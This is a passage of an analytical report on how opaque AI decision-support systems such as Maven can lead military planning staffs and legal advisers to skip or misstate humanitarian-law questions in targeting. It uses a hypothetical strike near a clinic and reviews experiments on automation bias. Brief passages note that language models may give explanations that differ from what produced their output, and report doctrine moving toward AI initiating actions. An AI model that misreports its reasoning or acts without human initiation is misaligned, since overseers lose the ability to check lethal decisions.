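# Keeping legal reasoning sound when opaque AI outputs feed military decisions

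## What legal advisers do in a planning staff and what AI systems add

Military headquarters now plan operations with AI decision-support systems, which provide information or recommendations for decisions that people formally make. When users cannot tell how a system reached its output, they may leave the law out of the decision or give legal grounds that misstate what the decision was based on.

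*Neglect* means that nobody asks a legal question the staff should have asked, or that someone asks it too late to matter. For example, a system might rank bridges by how much their loss would slow the enemy, and the staff might plan to strike the top one. Nobody asks until the aircraft are in the air whether that bridge also carries the next town's water main. *Misrepresentation* means that someone answers the legal question but misstates the law, the facts or the real basis of the decision, intentionally or not. A lawyer might write in good faith that two independent sources confirmed a target, when both were outputs that one system had drawn from the same drone video.

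Long before AI, tired staffs overlooked legal questions and lawyers signed inaccurate memos. AI systems add *opacity*, which means that users cannot tell how or on what basis a system reached its output, because the model is complex or secret or because they lack training.

### From mission to order

A planning staff is the group of officers who gather information, develop options and draft orders for a commander. The legal adviser is the lawyer for the commander and staff, called a judge advocate in the US forces. Armies organise this work differently, and the U.S. Army field manual *Legal Support to Operations* (FM 3-84, 2023) describes one arrangement. A division, very roughly 10,000 to 15,000 soldiers, has its own legal office under a staff judge advocate. A brigade combat team has three lawyers, one of whom handles targeting and the law of armed conflict.

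These lawyers have an awkward dual role. As staff officers, they follow the headquarters' procedures and help write the plan. They are also legal advisers to the commander, whom they can advise directly, and federal law forbids anyone in the defence department to interfere with the independence of their advice.

For planned operations, the Army uses a seven-step method called the military decision-making process. In the table, a course of action is one of the alternative plans that a staff develops and compares, and rules of engagement are the orders on when and how troops may use force.

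| Step | What the staff and commander do | What the legal adviser contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | Take in an order from higher headquarters, or anticipate one; divide up the planning time | No separate legal product |
| 2. Mission analysis | Work out what the order requires | Reads the higher headquarters' rules of engagement, no-strike list and engagement authorities; lists legal constraints, assumptions, tasks and risks |
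| 3. Course of action development | Draft alternative plans | Legal risks of each plan, and who has authority for what |
| 4. Course of action analysis | Play the plans through, usually in a war game | Ways to reduce the legal risks |
| 5. Course of action comparison | Evaluate the plans and recommend one | The legal risks that remain |
| 6. Course of action approval | The commander picks a plan, perhaps with changes | Updated constraints |
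| 7. Orders production | Write and issue the order | The legal annex, help with the rules of engagement, and a review of other annexes, including those on intelligence, targeting and detention |

The adviser uses the legal estimate, a written analysis of the law that bears on the mission and its options, to carry the work from one planning step to the next. The U.S. Army calls it the legal running estimate because the adviser keeps updating it. Some of its contents are administrative (where the lawyers are, how many damage claims have come in). Others matter directly to an attack, such as limits on targeting, the status of the no-strike list, and legal opinions the staff has requested but not yet received.

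The estimate also includes assumptions. When it is unclear whether a legal constraint applies, the adviser may assume that it does or doesn't so that planning can continue, but must then resolve the doubt through research and consultation. The Army defines legal risk narrowly, as damage to the mission from conduct that is or looks unlawful. One example it gives is choosing expediency over applying the rules on civilians fairly.

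Lawyers are supposed to take part in every step of planning. The Army acknowledges that this is hard with so few lawyers, and tells legal offices to choose the points in the process where they can help most. So a legal adviser can easily end up seeing an option only after other people or their software have shaped it.

Staffs choose what to attack through a separate cycle that runs alongside planning. US joint doctrine, which the US armed services share, divides this cycle into six phases, and NATO uses a very similar version. Staffs move back and forth between the phases, and each raises different legal questions.

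1. *End state and commander's objectives.* The commander sets out what the operation should achieve. Any later claim about the military advantage of a strike has to connect to this.
2. *Target development and prioritisation.* Analysts identify, verify and rank possible targets. The result is a set of target nominations, proposals to consider a person or object for attack, and the adviser asks whether each is a lawful target and whether it appears on the no-strike list.
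3. *Capabilities analysis.* Planners compare weapons and their likely effects. They usually prepare a collateral damage estimate here, a forecast, by a set method, of the civilian harm that a particular strike would cause.
4. *Commander's decision and force assignment.* The commander approves targets and assigns units to them, ideally with the legal advice in hand.
5. *Mission planning and execution.* Facts change, and the people carrying out the attack may have to call it off.
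6. *Assessment.* The staff works out what the strike did, to the enemy and to civilians.

The U.S. Army has its own four-step targeting process (decide, detect, deliver, assess). A targeting working group nominates targets, and a targeting board decides which ones to recommend to the commander. In large-scale combat, both may meet daily. When a target appears too late for those meetings, the staff uses dynamic targeting, a compressed procedure in which the collateral damage estimate may be hasty. The Army wants a judge advocate to sit beside the people running dynamic targeting, if feasible. In the decisive phase of a large war, commanders on the scene who direct these strikes have to ensure legal compliance themselves, and the lawyer's contribution may be limited to training done beforehand.

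### The rules the adviser applies

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its most complete treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which covers international armed conflicts.

*Distinction* (Articles 48, 51 and 52) is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. Because the assessment depends on those circumstances, a warehouse that held shells in March but holds only flour in May does not qualify in May merely because of what it held in March.

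*Precautions* (Article 57) are required of those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics with the aim of avoiding or reducing civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations.

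*Proportionality* (Article 51(5)(b), repeated in Article 57) bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula determines what is excessive. This question comes after the other two. An attack on a target that is not a military objective is unlawful whatever the advantage, and if a feasible change of timing or weapon would spare civilians, the staff should make that change before weighing the remaining harm.

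The words "expected" and "anticipated" refer to what the attacker could foresee, and lawyers judge a commander who got it wrong by the standard of the *reasonable commander*: what a competent commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor used this standard. It protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it does not excuse those who honestly believed something that no competent officer would have believed, or who ignored information within reach. What counts as "within reach" is harder to settle when the relevant information is inside a system that nobody present can question.

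The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and several other military powers are not parties either, but customary law still binds them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, published a study of customary law in 2005. The rules it identified as customary include those on distinction (Rules 1 and 7), proportionality (Rule 14) and precautions such as verification and the choice of weapons (Rules 15 to 17). According to the study, these rules apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States has disputed the study's method, but its military manuals require distinction, proportionality and precautions.

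None of these rules mentions AI. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* combines the organisation's observations with a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In it, the ICRC says that humans must make the legal determinations and remain responsible for them. The ICRC accepts that software may inform those determinations and may even help, because commanders have to assess information from all available sources. For the same reason, it thinks a commander who relies on one system's output alone is unlikely to have met that obligation.

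Article 82 of the Protocol requires states at all times, and the parties to a conflict during it, to ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level. They advise on how to apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on what instruction to give the armed forces about them. The ICRC's study treats a similar duty as customary for states (Rule 141).

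The terms "when necessary" and "appropriate level" in Article 82 let each state decide which headquarters get a lawyer, and for which decisions. The article does not oblige a commander to follow the advice or to obtain a lawyer's signature before an attack. But the duty is meant to provide advice on how the law applies, and a lawyer cannot give that advice without the facts. A lawyer who attends the meeting but cannot find out what a target nomination is based on is arguably only nominally available.

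### What the systems do in 2026

The most prominent American example is the Maven Smart System, a government-owned platform developed by Palantir. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes how it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. The article also relays officials' claim that they used the system to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. An October 2026 licence lets every Marine Corps command use Maven, and the Marines have moved their routine situation reports onto it.

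The Maven Smart System is no longer only for specialists. More than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the military's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Using one platform is convenient for the staff, but it may give the legal adviser fewer reasons to look again, because two displays in one platform may simply repeat the same data where two separate tools could disagree.

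Users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and track outcomes without leaving the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The department also offers its personnel commercial language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to requests, through a portal called GenAI.mil. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Maven had integrated one of these models, Anthropic's Claude. The Army's V Corps tried AI in its headquarters during a large exercise. In *The Brain of the Battlefield*, published by the military's media service DVIDS, an officer spoke of extending it to all staff sections, presumably including the lawyers.

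The attraction of AI systems is speed. Analysts at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recount a demonstration in which 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The comparison measures labour, not whether the targets were right, and a smaller staff has fewer people who might notice a wrong one. Most of the public evidence about Maven comes from officials or the services and concerns how many people use the system and how fast they work.

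Legal scholars distinguish information systems from recommendation systems. An *information system* supplies facts or estimates for a person to weigh, such as how many people are in a street. A *recommendation system* proposes a decision, such as which target to attack or which weapon to use, or conceivably a conclusion that an attack is proportionate. Critics argue that no statistical system is fit to offer that last judgement. The ICRC gives an example of each type. The information system classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while the recommendation system reports 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and recommends a strike with long-range artillery.

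Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, divide systems more finely into those that describe, those that predict and those that prescribe, and note that many do more than one of these. They found proposed uses at every level of command, from simulating an adversary's strategy to suggesting a weapon during a fight. As of September 2024, most reported cases were below the strategic level, in work such as detecting, nominating and prioritising targets.

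Informing and recommending are easy to distinguish in principle but hard to keep separate in practice. A map of suspected weapons stores is information, but a list ranking the same stores by priority becomes a recommendation when it goes to the targeting working group, even if the software's output doesn't contain the word "attack".

### Why users cannot see behind an output

People usually attribute the opacity of AI systems to their complexity. An older rule-based program, such as one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, always gives the same answer to the same input, and an engineer can identify the rule behind it. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from examples. It labels an object a missile because the object statistically resembles the things labelled "missile" in its training data. The ICRC observes that as these systems grow more complex, their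 assumptions become harder to show to users or to check, and that the systems can fail in ways that no test anticipated. A further problem arises when one system runs several analyses together and delivers a single result, because staff officers who once handled each stage can then only decide whether to trust that result.

Secrecy can make even a simple program opaque. An intelligence agency may withhold the source of a report, and a company may treat its model or training data as proprietary. Secrecy can also restrict what lawyers see. The U.S. Army warns that some legal posts require top-secret clearances and formal admission to particular compartments, and it therefore urges early planning. People outside the military see even less. Nadibaidze and colleagues, working from public sources, often could not determine which technologies a system contained or what part it had played in a particular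 use of force.

Other users understand less than they could because nobody has taught them. In March 2026 the Army announced plans to build Maven into its training and education (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). That same month, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in each region, was already using it. Their own units had surely trained some of those users, but the order of events suggests that adoption outpaced training.

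The right remedy depends on the source of the opacity. A legal adviser who cannot see a classified intercept needs a security clearance rather than a week's course, but the clearance will not make a neural network understandable. A staff that treats every difficulty as "the black box problem" may give up on questions that the right analyst could have answered over the phone.

### A building near a clinic

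In a hypothetical war between two states, a division is two days away from advancing through a town. Its decision-support system combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls. Overnight, the system flags a two-storey building as a probable weapons store, with a confidence score of 87 per cent, and ranks it fourth on a list of 30 proposed targets. The building is 60 metres from a clinic that is treating patients. The screen shows the score, a photograph and a note about lorries arriving at night, but not how much the lorries contributed to the score or what else did.

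The intelligence officer finds the label plausible, though lorries also supply clinics. The operations officer wants the building destroyed before the advance because rockets stored there could reach the river crossing. An aircraft with a guided bomb is available that night. The division's legal adviser first learns of the building when she receives the list, three hours before the targeting working group meets. She has clearance for the drone video but not for the intercepts, and has had half a day's training on the system. Nobody on the staff, including the contractor's technician, can explain the figure of 87.

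The legal adviser must advise on whether the building is a military objective today, and on what the division could feasibly do to find out, such as flying another drone pass, sending a patrol, or talking to someone who knows the street. If the building is a military objective, she must ask whether waiting another hour or using a smaller weapon would spare the patients, and whether the harm still expected would be excessive. The clinic also has special protection as a medical facility. The staff can propose a strike that night, another day of watching, or a route that avoids the building, and the commander wants its recommendation by 6 p.m.

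## How the law is left out or misstated between the machine and the commander

Before the legal adviser opens the list of 30 targets, software has labelled and ranked the building near the clinic, the intelligence officer has found the label plausible, and somebody has put it on a slide. The law can be left out or misstated at any of these points. There are four main ways it is neglected and three ways it is misrepresented. These come from legal commentary, one documented case and some experiments, and there is little public evidence of how often each occurs in a real headquarters.

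### Questions the software does not raise

A system's output covers what its developers built it to find. A system trained to find weapons stores produces a list of probable weapons stores that leaves out the people living beside them. Devitt (2022) traces this partly to how engineers spend their time. If they label many military targets and few protected objects, civilians will have a low priority in the system's output.

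The display can leave out a legal question even when the database holds the relevant data. A clinic might be in the same database as a target building 60 metres away, but if the target screen has no field for nearby protected sites, the officer has to think to ask about them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) uses the standard names for its two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because no alert appeared. Staff who treat the absence of a warning as clearance make an error of omission.

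Some legal questions would not fit in a data field anyway. Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, point out that AI performs well on clear goals that translate into mathematics, such as choosing which weapon to deploy. The evaluations that humanitarian law requires depend on context and are hard to convert into numbers. A staff can therefore get a very good answer about which bomb to use without learning whether the building is still a military objective.

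### What happens to a caveat

Suppose the analyst who first looks at the drone video types a note beside the score saying that the lorries could equally be supplying the clinic. The note has to survive four handoffs, first into the intelligence cell's summary, then into the target nomination, then onto a slide for the targeting working group, and finally into the commander's briefing. At each handoff a busy person shortens what they received. Someone could drop the note without meaning to hide anything, because it takes up a line, complicates a recommendation, and may have no box on the next form.

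To put invented numbers on this, say that each handoff keeps the caveat 80 per cent of the time. The chance that it reaches the commander is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

or 41 per cent. People who pass on four caveats out of five probably think of themselves as careful, and yet the commander would miss this one more often than not. For 90 per cent of caveats to arrive, each handoff would have to keep about 97 per cent of them.

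The model rests on four assumptions, none of them quite true: every handoff keeps caveats at the same rate, losses are independent, a caveat either arrives whole or vanishes, and nobody restores a lost one. If all four people judge importance in the same way, a caveat that survives the first summary will probably survive the rest, so its overall chance of arriving is nearer 80 per cent. If a slide template has no room for caveats, that chance is zero. Caveats also weaken gradually, from "the traffic fits a clinic just as well" to "some uncertainty about traffic", and the model would have to count the weaker version as either kept or lost.

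The arithmetic helps in comparing remedies, although 41 per cent is not an estimate for any real headquarters. If everyone takes a little more care and keeps 85 per cent of caveats instead of 80, the commander gets 52 per cent of them. If the handoffs stay as they were but the legal adviser reads the analyst's original entry and so recovers half of the caveats lost in the summaries, the commander gets 70 per cent.

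Software also adds handoffs, because one system's output often becomes another's input. Zhou and Greipl warn that a single error can compound or cascade when several systems feed one decision. A typed note may not transfer between systems at all, even though a score transfers easily.

### Late advice and missing checks

A legal adviser can only comment on the options she sees. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, uses the phrase "triage trap" for workflows that narrow the options long before a commander realises that anyone has made a choice. The article distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but picks the wrong one by giving the machine's recommendation too much weight. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other options. The article blames institutions more than software, arguing that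 workflows will narrow the choice where a command rewards speed and apparent certainty.

Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. If the software ranked an isolated depot outside the town thirty-fourth and the list stops at 30, the adviser can review every entry without learning that there was a comparison to make. A list of targets will also omit alternatives that are not targets, such as watching for another day or taking a route that avoids the building.

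Rules that require a human to approve each attack do not necessarily help. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that focusing on the person at the end of the process diverts attention from earlier stages such as data preparation. A headquarters could obtain the required approval, and a lawyer's agreement, after the important choices had already been made.

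A check can also be missed because everyone believes someone else has made it. The targeting cell assumes that the intelligence cell compared the building with the no-strike list, the intelligence cell assumes that the software did, and the lawyer assumes that no building could have got onto the target list without the comparison. Each assumption is fairly reasonable, but nobody makes the check. Bode uses the term "distributed agency" for arrangements in which the capacity to decide is spread across people and networked systems. In such an arrangement, it can be unclear who was responsible for a missing check.

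A wish to avoid guilt may also be a motive. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe "moral buffering", an often unconscious habit of easing guilt by letting the machine or the chain of command that authorised it share the blame. Human staffs did this long before AI, but a target that arrives with coordinates, a photograph and a score looks finished, as if somebody has already checked it.

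### Legal answers that misstate the basis

The simplest form of misrepresentation occurs when somebody reads a score as a legal finding. The 87 per cent on the adviser's screen measures, at best, how strongly the building resembles things that developers labelled as weapons stores. It does not show that the building is a military objective today, since the enemy may have emptied the store last week. Yet "87 per cent, weapons store" can become "87 per cent, military objective" on one slide and "confirmed military objective" on the next.

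This conflicts with the ICRC's position that humans must make the legal determinations. Zhou and Greipl describe the result, in which a person launches an attack based on an AI output without assessing whether the attack is lawful.

The law can be left out or misstated even when the output contains no legal language. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Greipl gives the example of a system that identifies threats by how people walk. It may flag a civilian whose disability or assistive device makes them move in ways that the training data did not include. If the result matches what the soldier already suspected, nobody is likely to notice the mistake. Greipl also warns that users may overlook how far the probabilistic logic of these systems differs from reasoning with norms. A probability reflects how closely a case resembles past ones, but a lawyer has to apply a rule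 to the case at hand, which may be an exception.

Staff can also misread a list of lawful targets as a list of targets they should attack. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that humanitarian law contains prohibitions and permissions but no duty to attack every lawful target. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything. As an illustration, he contrasts a human process that identifies a hundred legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty in a day. When an adviser clears fifty targets a day, staff working down a ranked list can easily conclude that they should attack them, although the adviser has said only that they may.

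A second way that misrepresentation can occur is when someone has to write down reasons. If the commander approves the strike, the adviser must record why the staff believed the building was a weapons store. The screen showed a note about lorries, so she writes that lorry traffic at night indicated weapons storage. This explanation is plausible but may be false, because nobody knows how much the lorries contributed to the score. She has presented a reason that would have justified the output as the reason the system produced it.

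If the intelligence officer watched the video herself, saw crates of the right length for rockets, and based her judgment on that, the memo can truthfully give this as her reason, whatever went on inside the software. The memo becomes misleading when the human evidence was thin and the decision rested mainly on the machine's output, but the memo presents the human evidence as the main basis. A reviewer applying the reasonable commander standard would then test the decision against information that was not its main basis. Asking the software for its reasons may not help, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its output.

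### What officials told the surveillance court

Lawyers can also describe the system wrongly to the people who rely on their advice. The documented example comes from intelligence work and did not involve modern AI. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks recounts that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how surveillance tools at the National Security Agency (NSA) operated and misrepresented the process to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. This US court sits in secret and rules on government requests for certain kinds of surveillance.

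On Deeks's account, the officials who answered to the court had misunderstood the tools, so they could describe them falsely without lying. A headquarters that uses AI has a similar gap in understanding between its lawyers and its engineers, and the gap is often wider because a contractor may have built the model. Deeks notes that government lawyers will find it hard to trace what data their own computer scientists used for training, and harder still to trace what a contractor used. She also cites the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body created by Congress, who interviewed numerous officials willing to admit that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

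Deeks expects errors like this one to become common as neural networks enter national security work. One older case can't establish that forecast, but it does show that trained officials with a formal duty to a court can get a technical system wrong. Military lawyers work with less time and usually less scrutiny.

In a planning staff, the legal adviser is normally speaking to a commander. If a contractor said on a training day that the system checks every target against the no-strike list, the adviser might repeat this to the commander. The statement could be true of the software and still mislead him if the system last imported the list on Tuesday and a clinic opened on Wednesday. A court can order the government to explain itself in writing, but a commander who wants a recommendation by 6 p.m. will probably take the lawyer's word.

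### Experiments on deference

Recent experiments with military subjects have mostly not found strong deference to these systems, at least in the simple form a laboratory can test. But much legal writing assumes that people who work with the systems will defer to them.

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Subjects classified a pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were more likely to over-trust it than people who knew almost nothing or a good deal.

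In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Each subject had ten or seven seconds to classify each of ten aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail, with parts of the image obscured. Subjects received advice in all but one condition. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from AI or a human, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. The table gives the subjects' practice scores and the main results for AI advice on the easier images, which showed enough for subjects to find the right answer themselves.

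| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row matters most to a legal adviser. When the AI was wrong, about one cadet in twelve followed it, compared with more than one in six members of the public. The cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to them.

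Kahn and colleagues think that military education and AI training explain the difference, but concede that they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the public had good reason to take advice, because their practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing between two answers. The adjusted estimates allow for practice scores, which weakens this explanation. But the groups also differed in nationality, and the surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly.

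Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups showed *algorithm aversion*, premature distrust of an algorithm, because subjects ignored right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. This conclusion looks weaker because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. The 236 cadets each saw five easier images, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 trials with advice in total, and the analysis has 516. The researchers accept that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

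The duty to verify targets also covers warnings from machines, and ignoring a correct output can be as deadly as trusting a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite the *USS Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, comes closer to the work of a targeting staff. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than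 when it came from the system, and the difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and asks readers to treat a single study with caution.

The comparison shows that these soldiers trusted the machine less than they trusted a colleague. It doesn't show whether they would have caught the machine's mistakes, because people who approve too many strikes on anyone's evidence would not defer to a machine more than to a colleague either.

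In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets each watch twelve clips of about 20 seconds, as if operating a remote gun, and decide whether to fire at a person who appeared. Some clips carried labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if humanitarian law and the rules of engagement required it. The labels made no statistically significant difference, but the object in the person's hand often did.

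The cadets had been told beforehand that labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored them altogether. With only 81 subjects, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. And the cadets could see the person for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the longer account of the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the result to fairly simple situations in which users feel confident in what they perceive. The staff considering the building near the clinic lack that confidence because they can't see inside it.

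*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This is encouraging, but stated trust is a poor guide to what a tired officer does with a bad recommendation.

The nearest evidence about lawyers comes from research on judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that risk-assessment software has had at most a very modest influence on judges, with no sign so far that they use it as a shortcut. One study in the review found that the recommendations' influence declined over time. The comparison with targeting is loose, because a defence lawyer can challenge the score in court, while nobody in the targeting meeting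 represents the patients.

### Explanations and judging first

An obvious remedy for over-reliance is to show users why a system reached its output. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information removed the gap between strikes proposed by the machine and those proposed by human officers. According to the abstract reprinted by Schneier on Security, explanations also led users to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

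This result is ambiguous for anyone worried about over-reliance. The explanations reduced distrust of the machine, which presumably means that people approved more of the strikes it recommended. The result would look the same whether the detail helped them recognise sound recommendations and decide better, or merely reassured them and led them to decide worse.

Civilian research is mixed on whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, finds that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI. The designs that work best get users to think critically about an output and verify it independently.

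These findings are compatible if an explanation helps mainly when it gives the user something to check. A list of the nights and hours when lorries arrived would let the intelligence officer compare them with what she knows of the clinic's deliveries, whereas a chart showing that "vehicle activity" contributed 31 per cent to the score would give her nothing to check. Whether armed forces should insist on explainable models at all is a question to settle before adoption.

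Another proposal is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In the West Point experiment, every subject classified the aircraft before hearing any advice, and few followed the AI when it was wrong. But no comparison group saw the advice first, so this result can't be attributed to judging first. Recording a judgement first may also make people defend their initial answer and resist good advice along with bad.

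A staff could still adopt the practice with little effort. The intelligence officer would write down what she sees in the drone video before seeing the score, and the general finding in favour of independent verification gives some reason to expect a benefit. But the method has a limit that does not show up with aircraft pictures. When a system selects 30 buildings from a town of several thousand, she has no chance to judge the ones it passed over.

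### From one subject to a headquarters

Experiments can isolate a cause, which records of real operations cannot, because researchers can change the source of the advice or add an explanation while keeping everything else the same. The results above are decent evidence against the belief that officers will approve without question whatever a screen shows them, but much weaker evidence about a staff that uses the same system every day for months.

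About half the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong, and the typical subject finished the survey in 12 minutes. A system that units rely on in the field would hopefully be right much more often, but that may make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A bad output may therefore be more dangerous when it follows months of good ones.

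The West Point experiment also counted only changes of mind. The ICRC warns that over-trust is especially likely when an output fits what the user already expects, and users don't change their minds in that situation. Such data would not include the intelligence officer who found the "weapons store" label plausible. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not measure errors of omission either, which are the errors that produce neglect.

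Organisations also make choices that individual operators don't control. Kahn and colleagues observe that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the harm comes from senior decisions and has little to do with individual bias. They apply this explanation to the controversy over Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected combatants. They think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that what mattered was the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept, though this reading is contestable. Devitt argues more generally that layers of information and decision software can nudge or even coerce people into complying with an algorithm's assessment.

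None of these experiments followed a caveat through four handoffs, varied when the lawyer saw the options, or asked a legal adviser to write reasons for an output she could not explain. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams and with mid- or late-career officers. The organisers of a staff exercise could go further by planting one false target and one important caveat in the data, letting the staff plan for two days, and then finding out how far each got through the planning process, who noticed, and what the legal adviser told the commander about them.

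## Reviewing a system before it is adopted

A legal review before adoption gives a lawyer a say while the official buying the software can still ask the supplier what a score of 87 per cent means, write the answer into the contract, or buy something else. Months or years later, a legal adviser who receives a list of 30 targets three hours before a meeting can't do much about the software that made it.

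### What a reviewer has to learn

The reviewer should start with the system's intended use, because the answers to the other questions depend on it. "Supports targeting" is too vague to test. "Flags buildings in open country that may hold rockets, for an analyst to examine" specifies a task, a setting and a user, so a division that runs the software over a town has plainly gone beyond the intended use. Klaudia Klonowska, who studies AI decision-support systems and the law of war, said in a March 2026 interview with the University of Amsterdam that armed forces use many AI applications before testing them properly, and for tasks they weren't designed for.

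Official policy can also change a system's intended use. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. A lawyer's approval of a tool for the first arrangement does not cover its use in the second.

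The reviewer also needs to know which places and objects the developers trained the model on, and how they determined what each picture showed. If analysts labelled buildings as weapons stores from aerial images and nobody looked inside, the model will reproduce their guesses, including the wrong ones. The number of clinics, schools and shops with night deliveries among the examples also matters.

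The single accuracy figure that suppliers like to quote is not enough to judge a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software flags 90 per cent of real weapons stores and wrongly flags 5 per cent of all other buildings, in every setting. A much smaller share of the flagged buildings would be real weapons stores in a town than around a military depot, because such stores are rarer in a town.

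| | Town | Depot area |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 3,000 | 200 |
| Real weapons stores | 20 | 40 |
| Real stores flagged | 18 | 36 |
| Other buildings flagged | 149 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 82% |

In the town, about eight in nine flags are wrong simply because the town has so many harmless buildings. In practice, the error rates would also differ between the two places. The reviewer therefore needs error rates for each setting and at least a rough estimate of how common real targets are there.

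A score of 87 shown for a building might mean that 87 per cent of the buildings with that score in tests turned out to be weapons stores, or it might be a measure of resemblance that nobody has ever compared with results. Reviewers should ask the supplier what share of the buildings that scored between 85 and 90 in testing really were stores. If the supplier can't answer, the score should probably be removed from the display, because officers will read it as a probability whatever the manual says. Raising users' trust in AI output is a poor reason to display a confidence score. *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (Klonowska, 2026), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with military practitioners, examines attempts to use scores for this purpose.

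Finally, the reviewer should find out what the output omits: whether the screen shows protected sites near a target, how old the no-strike list is, and what happens to candidates below the cut-off. These gaps are easy to fix in the specification but very hard to notice on the day of a strike.

### Whether a weapons review covers software that fires nothing

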